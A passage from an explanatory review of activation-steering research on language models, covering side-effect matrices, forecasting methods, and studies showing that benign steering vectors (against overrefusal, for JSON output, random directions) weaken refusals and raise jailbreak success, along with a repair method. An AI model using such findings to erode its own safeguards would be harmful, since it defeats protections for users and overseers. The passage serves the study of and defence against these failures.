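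These shifts may not match what a user would see. Across the main experiments, Gemma failed to give a valid answer to the political questions 35% of the time, and Llama 67% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two options, even when it would have written something else.

Which other behaviours change also depends on the steering method. On Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced unsupported claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of a given text, whereas CAA increased them. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement with ACE or CAA made it more biased. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition, the overlap between directions, as a possible cause, but they did not test this.

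### A map of 67 behaviours

SteeringSafety covers many side effects but only a few targets. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead steered dozens of behaviours and measured how each affected all the others. Their list of 67 includes everyday habits, such as using analogies, asking clarifying questions and adding comments to code, as well as safety behaviours. They built what they call a cross-effect matrix for each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

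1. For each behaviour, take about 50 pairs of prompts, one asking for the behaviour and one suppressing it. The average difference in activations at a middle layer gives the direction.
2. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays coherent.
3. Steer at five strengths across this range while the model answers 96 prompts. These include vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. Generate four answers per prompt at each strength.
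4. Have another model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line through the scores as strength increases. Average the slopes over all prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

The result is one entry in the matrix. If steering towards thoroughness raises the average score for humour steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.3 at the highest, the entry for thoroughness and humour is +0.3. The whole procedure used about 128,000 answers per model. Some directions did not reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change, so Ong and colleagues kept only 47 to 52 behaviours as steering targets, but they still measured side effects on the rest.

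Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant link, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The number varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

Most changes were modest. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and only 7% to 23% of significant effects exceeded half a point. These figures cover the full range from negative to positive strength, so an operator who turns an intervention up from zero would see roughly half as much change. The largest effect on the smaller Gemma model was a 1.09-point increase in initiative when it was steered to explain its policies clearly.

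The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model, from a different developer, ranked answers almost identically. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, only four behaviours reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance. The matrix is therefore better evidence of which behaviours change together according to a model judge than of how large the changes would seem to a person.

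#### Elaboration and terseness

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, each steered behaviour has a number for roughly how much steering it makes the model elaborate, and each measured behaviour has a number for how much it rises when the model elaborates. Multiplying the two gives the predicted change. If a direction has a value of 2, a behaviour with a value of 0.4 should rise by 0.8 points, and one with −0.3 should fall by 0.6. Explaining basic concepts first, showing initiative and giving examples rise with elaboration, while minimal answers and punchy marketing copy fall.

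This pattern seems to come from steering rather than from how the judge scores answers. When Ong and colleagues scored answers from unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The elaboration pattern also remained after they corrected the scores for answer length.

An operator could therefore expect many interventions to make a model wordier or terser as a side effect, but could not predict individual effects from this alone. For roughly half of the significant links, most of the effect lay outside the main pattern. On the two Gemma models, so did most of the effect on safety behaviours.

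### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

Comparing steering directions is a simple way to guess side effects. If two directions point nearly the same way (high cosine similarity), steering along one should increase the other behaviour too. But cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered.

Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between the two directions can't predict both effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. If a positive score predicts an increase, a similarity of 0.3 would be wrong about the second effect, and −0.3 would be wrong about the first.

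When steering each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Nearly all of these pairs still had opposite signs when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Opposite-sign pairs can't fully account for these low figures. They make up 26% of mutually linked pairs, but a perfect symmetric score would be wrong about only one effect in each, so it could still get 87% of the signs right. Similarity between directions must also miss much of what happens in pairs whose effects agree in sign. The next section discusses the special case of similarity to a refusal direction.

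This weakens the case for making directions perpendicular to each other, which MAT-STEER does to reduce interference. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering results worsened significantly when the directions for agreeableness and openness, which depended on each other, were made perpendicular. Ong and colleagues also cite a later study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in which perpendicular directions still interfered.

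### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses two vectors for each behaviour. One is its steering direction v, which changes the behaviour. The other is a probe r, which detects the behaviour in activations four or five layers later. The method also estimates a matrix W that predicts how the layers in between transform an activation. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

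**(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ**

A positive result predicts an increase and a negative one a decrease. The researchers train the probes and W on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, so they can make these predictions without steering it.

A small example shows how the two effects can have opposite signs. Let thoroughness have the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and let uncertainty disclosure have the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Assume W leaves vectors unchanged. Steering towards thoroughness then changes uncertainty disclosure by (1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5. Steering towards either behaviour changes the other even though the two steering directions have a cosine similarity of zero.

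To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out one behaviour at a time and forecast its side effects. They included only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that their probes could detect reliably. They flagged the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects and checked whether each forecast had the right sign. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. In the table, "large" means the largest 10% of measured effects.

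| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases with the right sign | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Same test using cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Large effects that the method flagged | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Right sign among those | 90% | 97% | 91% |

The forecasts did better than guessing, but their advantage over cosine similarity on this test was too small to be statistically clear. They ranked the full list of side effects better than cosine similarity did. They also cover behaviours with no known working steering direction, because they need only a probe for the behaviour being measured.

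Missed effects are a bigger problem than wrong signs for someone relying on the method. Suppose a developer forecasts 1,000 possible side effects and checks the 100 that the method flags. The method would predict the wrong sign for 22 to 32 of those. Only about 20 would be among the 100 largest real effects, compared with 10 if the developer had picked at random, so about 80 of the largest effects would go unchecked. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62% to 69% of the large effects, but the developer would have to test 500 cases.

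The forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than what to skip. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers replaced the predicted change in activations with the real one, the forecasts improved only modestly on one model and hardly at all on the others.

Past measurements predict the size of effects better than the forecast does. Some behaviours change easily whichever behaviour is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Picking the five behaviours that had changed most under other interventions found large effects 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast's top five. Developers can use this method once they have tested many interventions on a model, but not when the model is new.

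Further training can also create new side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour brought out a second behaviour after fine-tuning had linked the two. Without that fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength tested. A developer who fine-tunes a model would therefore need to measure the side effects of steering again, even if the intervention has not changed.

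## Can a well-meant intervention weaken a model's safeguards?

Steering a chat model towards a harmless aim can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. In 2026 several groups reported this for aims such as reducing needless refusals or producing tidier output. A standard safety test can miss the problem, because the model sometimes still refuses plainly harmful requests but becomes much less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one group has found a way to undo most of the damage in the cases it tested.

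### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only the property it targets. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity: the model keeps the behaviours most closely related to the target, called control properties.
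- Robust specificity: the model keeps those control properties under a distribution shift, when inputs differ from the ones used to build the intervention.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request resembles one about weapons, and an operator wants to reduce this kind of overrefusal. An intervention that does so has control specificity if the model still refuses plainly harmful requests. It has robust specificity if the model also refuses them when someone adds a jailbreak. Both are measured by comparing the model's scores with and without steering.

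The losses of fluency and exam accuracy described earlier were failures of general specificity, which is what most researchers check. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, including ITI and activation addition. Eight included a test of general specificity, two included at least a partial test of control specificity, and none included a test of robust specificity.

### Steering against overrefusal

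Goyal and Daumé then tested five methods for reducing overrefusal on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four add a direction to the activations. DiffMean uses the difference between average activations, LinearProbe uses a probe's weights, SSV trains a vector to make good answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines a probe with that kind of training. The fifth, PartialOR, ablates a direction for overrefusal after making it perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals. All five methods took account of refusals of harmful requests when learning their directions, which provided some guidance for preserving those refusals.

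The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| DiffMean | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| LinearProbe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
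| SSV | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| PartialOR | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Every method made the model answer more harmless requests. Safety on plainly harmful requests mostly held, except for a drop of 0.10 with LinearProbe. Under jailbreaks, safety fell by 0.19 to 0.30 from a baseline of 0.55, a loss of between a third and just over half.

Every method also reduced safety under jailbreaks on the other three models, by 0.05 to 0.18. The smallest drop came from SSV on Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering also cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33, so the drop may be small because the model became worse at writing harmful answers. General ability held up in nearly all the other cases.

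Plain refusals survived partly because of how Goyal and Daumé chose each intervention's strength. They picked the strength that gave the widest gap between how often the model answered harmless-looking requests and how often it answered harmful ones. This protected plain refusals but did not account for jailbreaks. An operator could easily tune an intervention the same way, see it pass a safety test, and deploy it.

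On Llama 3.1 8B, the methods that made the model answer more harmless requests generally also caused a larger loss of resistance to jailbreaks. This trade-off was less consistent on other models. On Llama 3.2 3B, for example, LinearProbe gave the second-largest gain in harmless requests answered (0.29) and the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks (0.08).

A similar loss occurred in a test that didn't involve refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training, which is useful if the text is more recent. The steered models still answered correctly from memory when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading text led them to wrong answers more often than before steering.

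### Output format, truthfulness and random directions

An intervention against overrefusal acts on refusals directly, so some loss of safety is not very surprising. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in *Steering Externalities* when the steering had an aim unrelated to refusal. In their scenario, a developer steers a model before offering it to the public, and an attacker can only send it text.

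Researchers steered three models towards writing JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. On Llama 2 7B, the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61% to 74%. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer also rose, from 0% to 11.5%, without any jailbreak.

A second vector, meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, did more damage. Llama 3 8B already refused only 2% of those requests. Steering cut this to zero but raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 2% to 38.5%.

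Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time on the unmodified Llama 2 model, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the vector for fewer refusals. Two other attacks also succeeded more often on the steered model, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues ran these two attacks on only 50 requests, so each difference represents just two to seven requests and is weak evidence on its own.

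The version of *Steering Externalities* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning, so the problem may affect interventions with the same purpose as ITI.

Even steering a model in a random direction can weaken its safeguards. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered several families of models in random directions, which raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%. (The preprint reported 2% to 27%.) Steering with sparse-autoencoder features for benign concepts had a comparable effect.

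By contrast, Ong and colleagues found in a small check that steering with random directions barely changed the scores in their study of 67 behaviours, described in the previous section. Those scores are averages over many ordinary and borderline requests, so a few harmful answers may not show up in them. The two groups' steering strengths are also hard to compare.

Some steering vectors strengthen a model's safeguards. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026; a different group from ITI's developers) steered six models towards a range of behaviours. Depending on the behaviour, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points. As might be expected, steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) generally made jailbreaks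 more successful. Less predictably, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

In the Qwen family, larger models started with lower jailbreak success rates but changed more under steering. A developer therefore can't assume that a better-defended model will be less affected by steering.

### Why do refusals weaken?

Xiong and colleagues offer a simplified picture. Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activation h onto some direction w, which measures how harmful a request seems, is above a threshold. Adding αv to the activation then changes this score by

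α(w·v)

If the change is negative and large enough, the model no longer refuses.

This could explain why a model can keep refusing plainly harmful requests while becoming easier to jailbreak. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 0. A plainly harmful request scores 5, the same request inside a jailbreak scores 1, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses scores 0.5. An intervention that lowers every score by 2 leaves them at 3, −1 and −1.5. The model still refuses the plainly harmful request, but it now answers both the harmless one, as intended, and the jailbreak.

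Goyal and Daumé have some evidence for this. They plotted activations from one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without jailbreaks did. The plot fits the explanation, but a two-dimensional view of one layer can't show that this closeness causes the failures.

Xiong and colleagues similarly plotted harmful requests before and after steering. With either vector, about 60% of the requests moved to the harmless side of a dividing line. The plot used t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances, so the 60% is not a reliable measure of lost safety.

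Their other explanation is that steering changes how an answer begins. A model usually signals a refusal in its first few words and then tends to continue the way it began. When Xiong and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of steered and unsteered models, the KL divergence was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. A JSON vector could therefore weaken refusals just by making the model more likely to open with a data structure than with an apology.

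#### The dispute over the refusal direction

In the formula above, the change depends on w·v, the overlap between the steering vector and the direction behind refusals. If only this overlap mattered, a developer could check a vector's safety by calculating it, without testing the model.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues found strong support for part of this idea. They estimated a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and compared each steering vector's cosine similarity to this direction with its effect on jailbreak success. In five of the six models the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so jailbreaks succeeded less often with vectors that pointed along the refusal direction and more often with vectors that pointed against it. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relationship. These figures come from the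 kind of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect and, judging by the reported statistics, from only about nine vectors per model.

The same overlap seemed to affect how often models refused harmless requests. On Qwen models, a vector that pointed against the refusal direction reduced these false refusals, while one that pointed along it increased them sharply. Choosing vectors that make jailbreaks fail may therefore bring back false refusals.

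To test whether overlap causes the changes in safety, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the overlapping part from each vector and steered again. The effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 15% to 25% on average in the five larger models, which suggests that overlap is not the only cause. For Qwen 2.5 14B under the same kind of jailbreak, the average change in success rate fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

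They suggest two reasons why so much remained. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, and later layers may rebuild the part they removed. In either case, similarity to a single refusal direction would be partly a sign of wider interference, not its main cause.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap with the refusal direction can't explain their results at all. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, to any given direction, so very few of the 1,000 random directions they tried could have come close to the refusal direction by chance. Yet 387 of the 1,000 made a model answer at least 5 of 100 harmful requests.

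This count is less decisive than it seems, because a long vector can have a large effect even if it overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction. A shift of 64 units at a cosine similarity of 1/64 still moves the activation by 1 unit along that direction, which may be enough to change whether the model refuses a request near the threshold.

Their second argument is harder to answer. If every vector worked by lowering the same score, the requests closest to the threshold should be the first ones the model answers, whichever vector was used. Instead, a vector that made the model answer one harmful request usually failed on others, so different vectors seem to disturb refusals in different ways.

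Ong and colleagues tested the overlap idea with about 50 steering directions per model. The correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. It should have been clearly positive if similarity predicted the effect. The 95% confidence intervals all included zero, and the highest upper limit was 0.19, so a moderate positive correlation is unlikely.

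This doesn't directly contradict the findings of Li, Fastowski and colleagues, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model treated borderline requests, many of them harmless, and did not test jailbreaks. Similarity might predict what happens under one kind of attack without predicting ordinary refusals.

Overlap is probably one of several causes, since removing it reduced the effect somewhat. But low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe, as Ong and colleagues also conclude. To check, a developer has to attack the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend doing this before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

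### Removing the harmful part

One possible fix is to include harmful requests among the examples used to build a vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this for the vector that reduces refusals. In early tests, the model was safer with the new vector than with the original, both with and without jailbreaks, and the new vector kept the benefit for harmless requests. But Goyal and Daumé's methods also took harmful requests into account and still lowered resistance to jailbreaks.

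Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead repair an existing steering vector. Their method ablates one direction, r, from the vector itself and then rescales the result to the original length. They presented the work at ICML 2026 as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*.

This is the same subtraction that Li, Fastowski and colleagues used, except that r is no longer the standard refusal direction. An optimisation procedure searches for the r whose removal makes the steered model most likely to refuse harmful requests, under two constraints. The model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the target behaviour, and refusals of harmless requests must not rise above the unsteered model's level. The procedure increases the weight of a constraint when a candidate violates it and reduces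 the weight when the candidate satisfies it. (Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the gating method of that name in an earlier section.)

The tests covered vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power, and showing awareness of being an AI. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The averages cover all three behaviours and seven conditions, one without a jailbreak and six with different kinds of jailbreak. The worst case is the highest rate for any single combination of behaviour and condition.

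| | Qwen 2.5 7B, average (worst) | Qwen 2.5 14B, average (worst) | Llama 3.1 8B, average (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

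Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the standard one. It brought the average below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and to within 1 point of that level on Llama.

The improvement also carried over to attacks that were not used in the optimisation, although Goyal and Daumé had warned that tuning on known jailbreaks might not protect against new ones. Li and Kasneci optimised r on three kinds of jailbreak and then tested three others, which adapt their wording to the target. With the original vectors at the highest strength, one of these new attacks succeeded 47.7 points more often on Qwen 2.5 14B than without steering. With the repaired vectors, the increase was 1.4 points, and no attack's success rate, averaged over the three behaviours, rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate on any model at any tested strength.

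The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On average, they shifted the target behaviour by 105% of the original amount on Qwen 2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 2.5 14B. False refusals didn't increase noticeably on everyday instructions. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, they rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector, but were never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model.

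Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separate from the useful part, but their own checks show that the separation is delicate. When Llama was steered with the vector for accepting correction, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised false refusals by 13 points compared with the unsteered model. Dropping both constraints raised them by 50 points and reversed the intended effect, because the model refused most requests. Removing two directions instead of one from a Qwen vector made jailbreaks slightly less successful but more than halved the vector's effect on the target behaviour.

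The repair procedure may be adding protection as well as removing damage, since it also rewards refusals beyond the unsteered level. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the repaired vectors made jailbreaks less successful on average whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them. If a vector only shifted a refusal score up or down, one of the two should have made jailbreaks more successful.

The method requires a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and a separate optimisation for each steering vector. Li and Kasneci tested it on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they chose the three behaviours that respond most reliably to steering.

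None of those three behaviours is about refusing. The wanted and unwanted effects are probably harder to separate when the aim is to reduce overrefusal, because both consist of fewer refusals. On Llama, the original vector for self-awareness incidentally reduced false refusals on borderline requests by 4.4 points, and the repaired one by only 0.2. PartialOR, which Goyal and Daumé included because it is designed to separate overrefusal from genuine refusal, still lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety score under jailbreaks by 0.25.

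## Does an intervention still work on new inputs and other models?

An intervention that works on average can still have the opposite effect on some examples of the task it was built for, lose its effect when the prompt changes, do nothing on a different model, or stop working partway through a long answer. Researchers have documented all four failures, mostly on open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

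### Examples pushed the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of steering varies from one question to the next. They used two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. Each question had one option that showed the trait and one that did not. For each set, they used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of option as the steering vector, and added it at one layer, at the last token before the answer.

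Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

**propensity = logit of the option that shows the behaviour − logit of the other option**

At a propensity of 0, the two options are equally likely. At 2, the option that shows the behaviour is about seven times as likely. Tan and colleagues computed the propensity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results, whose slope they call steerability. If the propensity rises steadily from −3 at the lowest strength to 3 at the highest, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector makes the intended behaviour less likely.

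Earlier work had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues computed the slope for individual questions and found that it varied widely within every set. In several sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers shuffled the options so that the behaviour appeared equally often under A and B, yet some vectors worked much better when it was under B, and others when it was under A. Many models have a general preference for one letter, and adjusting the logits can correct that preference but not this problem, because here the letter affects how far steering moves the logits. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained even after the researchers accounted for the format.

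Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). Steering lowered the propensity for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A lower propensity doesn't always change the answer, since a model that strongly favours one option may still choose it after a small shift away from it.

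### Why a positive average says little

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Each training question has a difference vector, which is the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of these difference vectors. In this example, adding s changes a question's propensity by the dot product of s and that question's difference vector.

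| Question | Own difference | Effect of adding s = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | +8 |
| 2 | (4, −1) | +8 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | −4 |
| Average | (2, 0) | +4 |

The average effect is +4, but results get worse on a third of the questions. Doubling the strength doubles both the average effect, to +8, and the harm to question 3.

Under this assumption, the average effect on the training questions can't be negative, whatever the differences look like. If Δ is a question's own difference, then

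average of Δ·s = (average of Δ)·s = s·s ≥ 0

A positive average therefore shows only that the differences do not cancel out completely.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of the work by Braun and colleagues, identifies two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between s and each question's own difference. In the example above it is only about 0.31, because question 3 points the opposite way. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along s:

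**d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / √(average of the two groups' variances)**

Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure went with larger steering effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way.

Disagreement also shortens the steering vector s, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as s in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean a directional agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. The relative spread of the lengths was similar in both groups, so the main problem seems to be inconsistent direction.

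Better training data may not fix this. Braun and colleagues wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with added instructions or worked examples. Two of the resulting vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet vectors from the seven kinds of prompt performed about equally well overall and tended to do badly on the same datasets. More data of the same kind would not help much either, since about 150 pairs were enough to determine the vector's direction in most datasets. These results suggest that some behaviours do not correspond to any single direction that a constant shift could use.

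A classifier that accounts for the covariance of the activations fully separated the two groups even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because the classifier was fitted to the same 1,000 activations it separated, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. When each activation has more numbers than there are activations, some direction will nearly always separate the groups, even if the labels are random.

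A developer can compute directional agreement and d′ before steering, so they are useful as a quick first check. They help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but can't identify the individual questions on which steering will fail. The evidence is also limited to one 7-billion-parameter model, one steering method and two-option questions.

### When the prompt changes

A deployed intervention has to work with system prompts and user messages that its developer never saw. Tan and colleagues tested this by building steering vectors with one prompt and applying them with another that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt usually still worked with the new one. The correlation between steerability with the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average with the new prompts.

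They also compared each transferred vector with one built for the new prompt:

**relative steerability = slope with the transferred vector / slope with a vector built for the new prompt**

If a transferred vector has a slope of 1.2 and a purpose-built one has a slope of 2, the transferred vector's relative steerability is 0.6. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people often steer a model towards behaviour it would not normally show. For example, a developer might build an honesty vector while the model is mostly honest and then need it under a prompt that makes the model lie.

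The correlations behind this warning were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), so it describes only a tendency. Herbster and colleagues, discussed earlier, did restore much of a model's honesty under a malicious system prompt. But they had built their direction partly from answers written under dishonest prompts, so this was not an entirely new kind of input.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested a wider range of changes. They chose each method's strength once, on separate calibration data, and kept it fixed, as an operator would have to. Then they altered the questions in several ways:

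- Role: an introduction tells the model that an AI governance body is assessing it.
- Rule: the prompt imposes a stance, such as always taking the side of humans.
- Labels: the options are numbered 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
- Base64: the question appears in an encoding that represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

The researchers also translated questions into Chinese and rebuilt the vectors from only 5% to 15% of the training data. The table shows the average probability of the refusing option when they steered towards refusal with the difference between averages.

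| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, original prompt | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steered, original prompt | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Steered, role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Steered, rule | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Steered, new labels | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Steered, Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Steered, 10% of training data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

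Changing the labels or using less data made little difference. The imposed rule did more damage. With it, the steered versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen were less likely to refuse than the unsteered versions were with the original prompt.

Encoding the question in Base64 brought every model to about 0.5. Ding and colleagues treat this as a failure of steering, but a model that can't decode the question would also split its probability evenly between two options. They don't report how the unsteered models did on the altered prompts, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The missing baseline also affects the other rows, since a role description alone might make a model refuse more often.

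The benchmark turns these results into three pass-or-fail tests. The first requires a strong and consistent effect on ordinary prompts, including a probability of at least 0.70 and a rise of at least 0.15. The second allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points on general ability. The third requires the steered model to keep at least 80% of its original probability under the worst alteration. Ding and colleagues report eight combinations of model and method for refusal. All eight failed the first test, four passed the second, and one passed the third.

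The one pass, by the Gemma model in the table, is misleading. Gemma's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, retaining 83% of its original value, while Llama 2 7B's fell from 0.77 to 0.51, retaining 66%. Both ended near 0.5, and Gemma passed because steering had achieved less on it to begin with.

The benchmark also uses the name "ITI" for a method that differs from Li and colleagues'. This version adds a probe's direction to the residual stream at one layer instead of intervening on individual attention heads, so its failures are not evidence about the original ITI. The hallucination results also need caution, because every figure for Llama 2 7B is identical to the one for a different behaviour, which is probably a copying error.

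Jailbreaks also change the prompt, and they caused the larger losses described in the previous section. In most of SteerScope's tests in other languages, the steered concept still appeared but answers became less relevant.

### Truth directions across topics and tasks

A truthfulness intervention built from one kind of question helps with other inputs only if the same direction also represents truth for those inputs. Most tests of this use probes, which give weaker evidence than a change in the model's answers.

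Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over between datasets, including to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with a classifier that uses only the wording. On most of the datasets this classifier did little better than guessing, so wording alone can't explain how well the probes worked there. Transfer was much worse when the probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong, presumably because the number pairs that make "larger than" true make "smaller than" false. The probe was right only 7% of the time on Llama 2 13B and 55% on Llama 2 70B.

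In the smaller model, the direction seems to have tracked the order of the numbers more than the truth of the statements. Steering along it would probably have pushed the model towards false answers about "smaller than". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that how well a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, which fits the gap between the two Llama models.

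Different tasks can also have different truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. The word "orthogonal" somewhat overstates the result, since a cosine similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be much closer to 90.

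Instructions in the prompt can bring truth directions closer together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred well to factual statements, but a probe trained on another set transferred poorly. When the prompt told the model to judge whether the statement was true, the second probe ranked a true factual statement above a false one 96% of the time. Even with these instructions, truth directions failed on harder tasks, where the activations for true and false statements overlapped heavily.

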